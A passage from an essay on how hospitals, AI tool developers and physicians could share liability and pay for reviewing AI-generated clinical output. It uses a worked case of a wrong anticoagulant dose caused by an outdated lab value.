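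The hospital could put the developer's stated error rate in its contract. If audits then found a higher rate, the developer would have to pay for extra review or for part of the resulting harm. Developers might respond by testing on easy cases, or by stating a rate so high that they could never exceed it. A vague warning that the output "may contain errors" similarly protects the developer without giving the clinician anything to act on. An update can also make the stated rate outdated, so the contract would need to require notice of changes and new tests.

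Insurance could compensate the patient while the parties argue about blame. *Policy on Deployment of AI in Healthcare* (2024), from CPME, an organization of European doctors, encourages insurance cover for AI. Premiums that depend on audit results give hospitals and developers a much stronger reason to reduce errors than premiums that are the same for everyone.

#### What sharing could weaken

Sharing responsibility could make checking less careful. If the hospital takes on part of the clinician's loss from a mistake, the clinician has less reason to check, as the model by Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi would predict. But the hospital then has more reason to provide time and better tools, so checking could improve or worsen overall. No study described here has measured the net effect.

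Some errors will also not clearly be any one party's responsibility. If a summary omits a seizure, the checker may have nothing to flag, the hospital may never have considered that kind of omission, and the developer's error rate may not include it. The agreement therefore needs to name a party that is responsible by default. The hospital is a reasonable choice because it selected the tool, set the conditions of use and can buy insurance. It can also recover money from the developer much more easily than a patient could.

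### Who pays for review time

These duties mean little unless someone pays for the time they take. In the earlier model of one answer, checking a quarter of the claims halves the time a draft saves, from 9 minutes to 4.5. At 20 drafts a day, that cuts the daily saving from 180 minutes to 90.

If the hospital plans for the larger saving and fills all 180 minutes with visits, the physician is 90 minutes short every day. They can skip the checks or do them unpaid in the evening, and the hospital's accounts look the same either way. A hospital that expects review should plan for the smaller saving and compare it with measured review times. If the tool is unprofitable at the smaller saving, the original business case depended on physicians skipping the checks.

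Insurers could instead pay a fee for each review. This would make the work visible, but it would also reward many quick sign-offs, since the insurer can't easily tell them from careful reviews. Protected time doesn't create that incentive, although a manager under pressure can take the time away. Making the developer bear part of the cost, through a lower price or a refund for excess errors, gives it a reason to make output easier to check. This approach probably works best for large hospitals with the power to negotiate.

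The medical profession has not settled who is responsible for AI output that no one has fully checked. The American Medical Association's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) sets out core responsibilities that physicians should keep as technology changes. Medical Economics' *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (2026) describes the framework as a foundation for further work on how payment and policy must change.

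### One wrong dose under a shared arrangement

Suppose the 81-year-old man had a bleed after a month on the full dose of apixaban, which the tool had recommended because it used the outdated creatinine. Who deserves most of the blame depends on what the records show:

| What the records show | Who deserves most of the blame |
|---|---|
| The checker flagged the old creatinine, and the physician had time to review it but dismissed the flag unopened | The physician |
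| The hospital had exempted anticoagulant doses from review to save time | The hospital |
| The developer stated that the tool always used the newest result, and an update had broken that function | The developer |
| The physician had seen the result of 1.6 that morning and signed anyway | The physician |

More than one row can apply. If the hospital had exempted these doses and the update had also failed, the hospital and the developer would share the cost. The physician may still deserve some of the blame in those rows, because the dose depended on the creatinine level.

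In every case, someone has to call the man, explain what happened, correct the dose and arrange his follow-up. That should be the physician who prescribed the drug, even if an inquiry later finds that the physician could not reasonably have caught the error.
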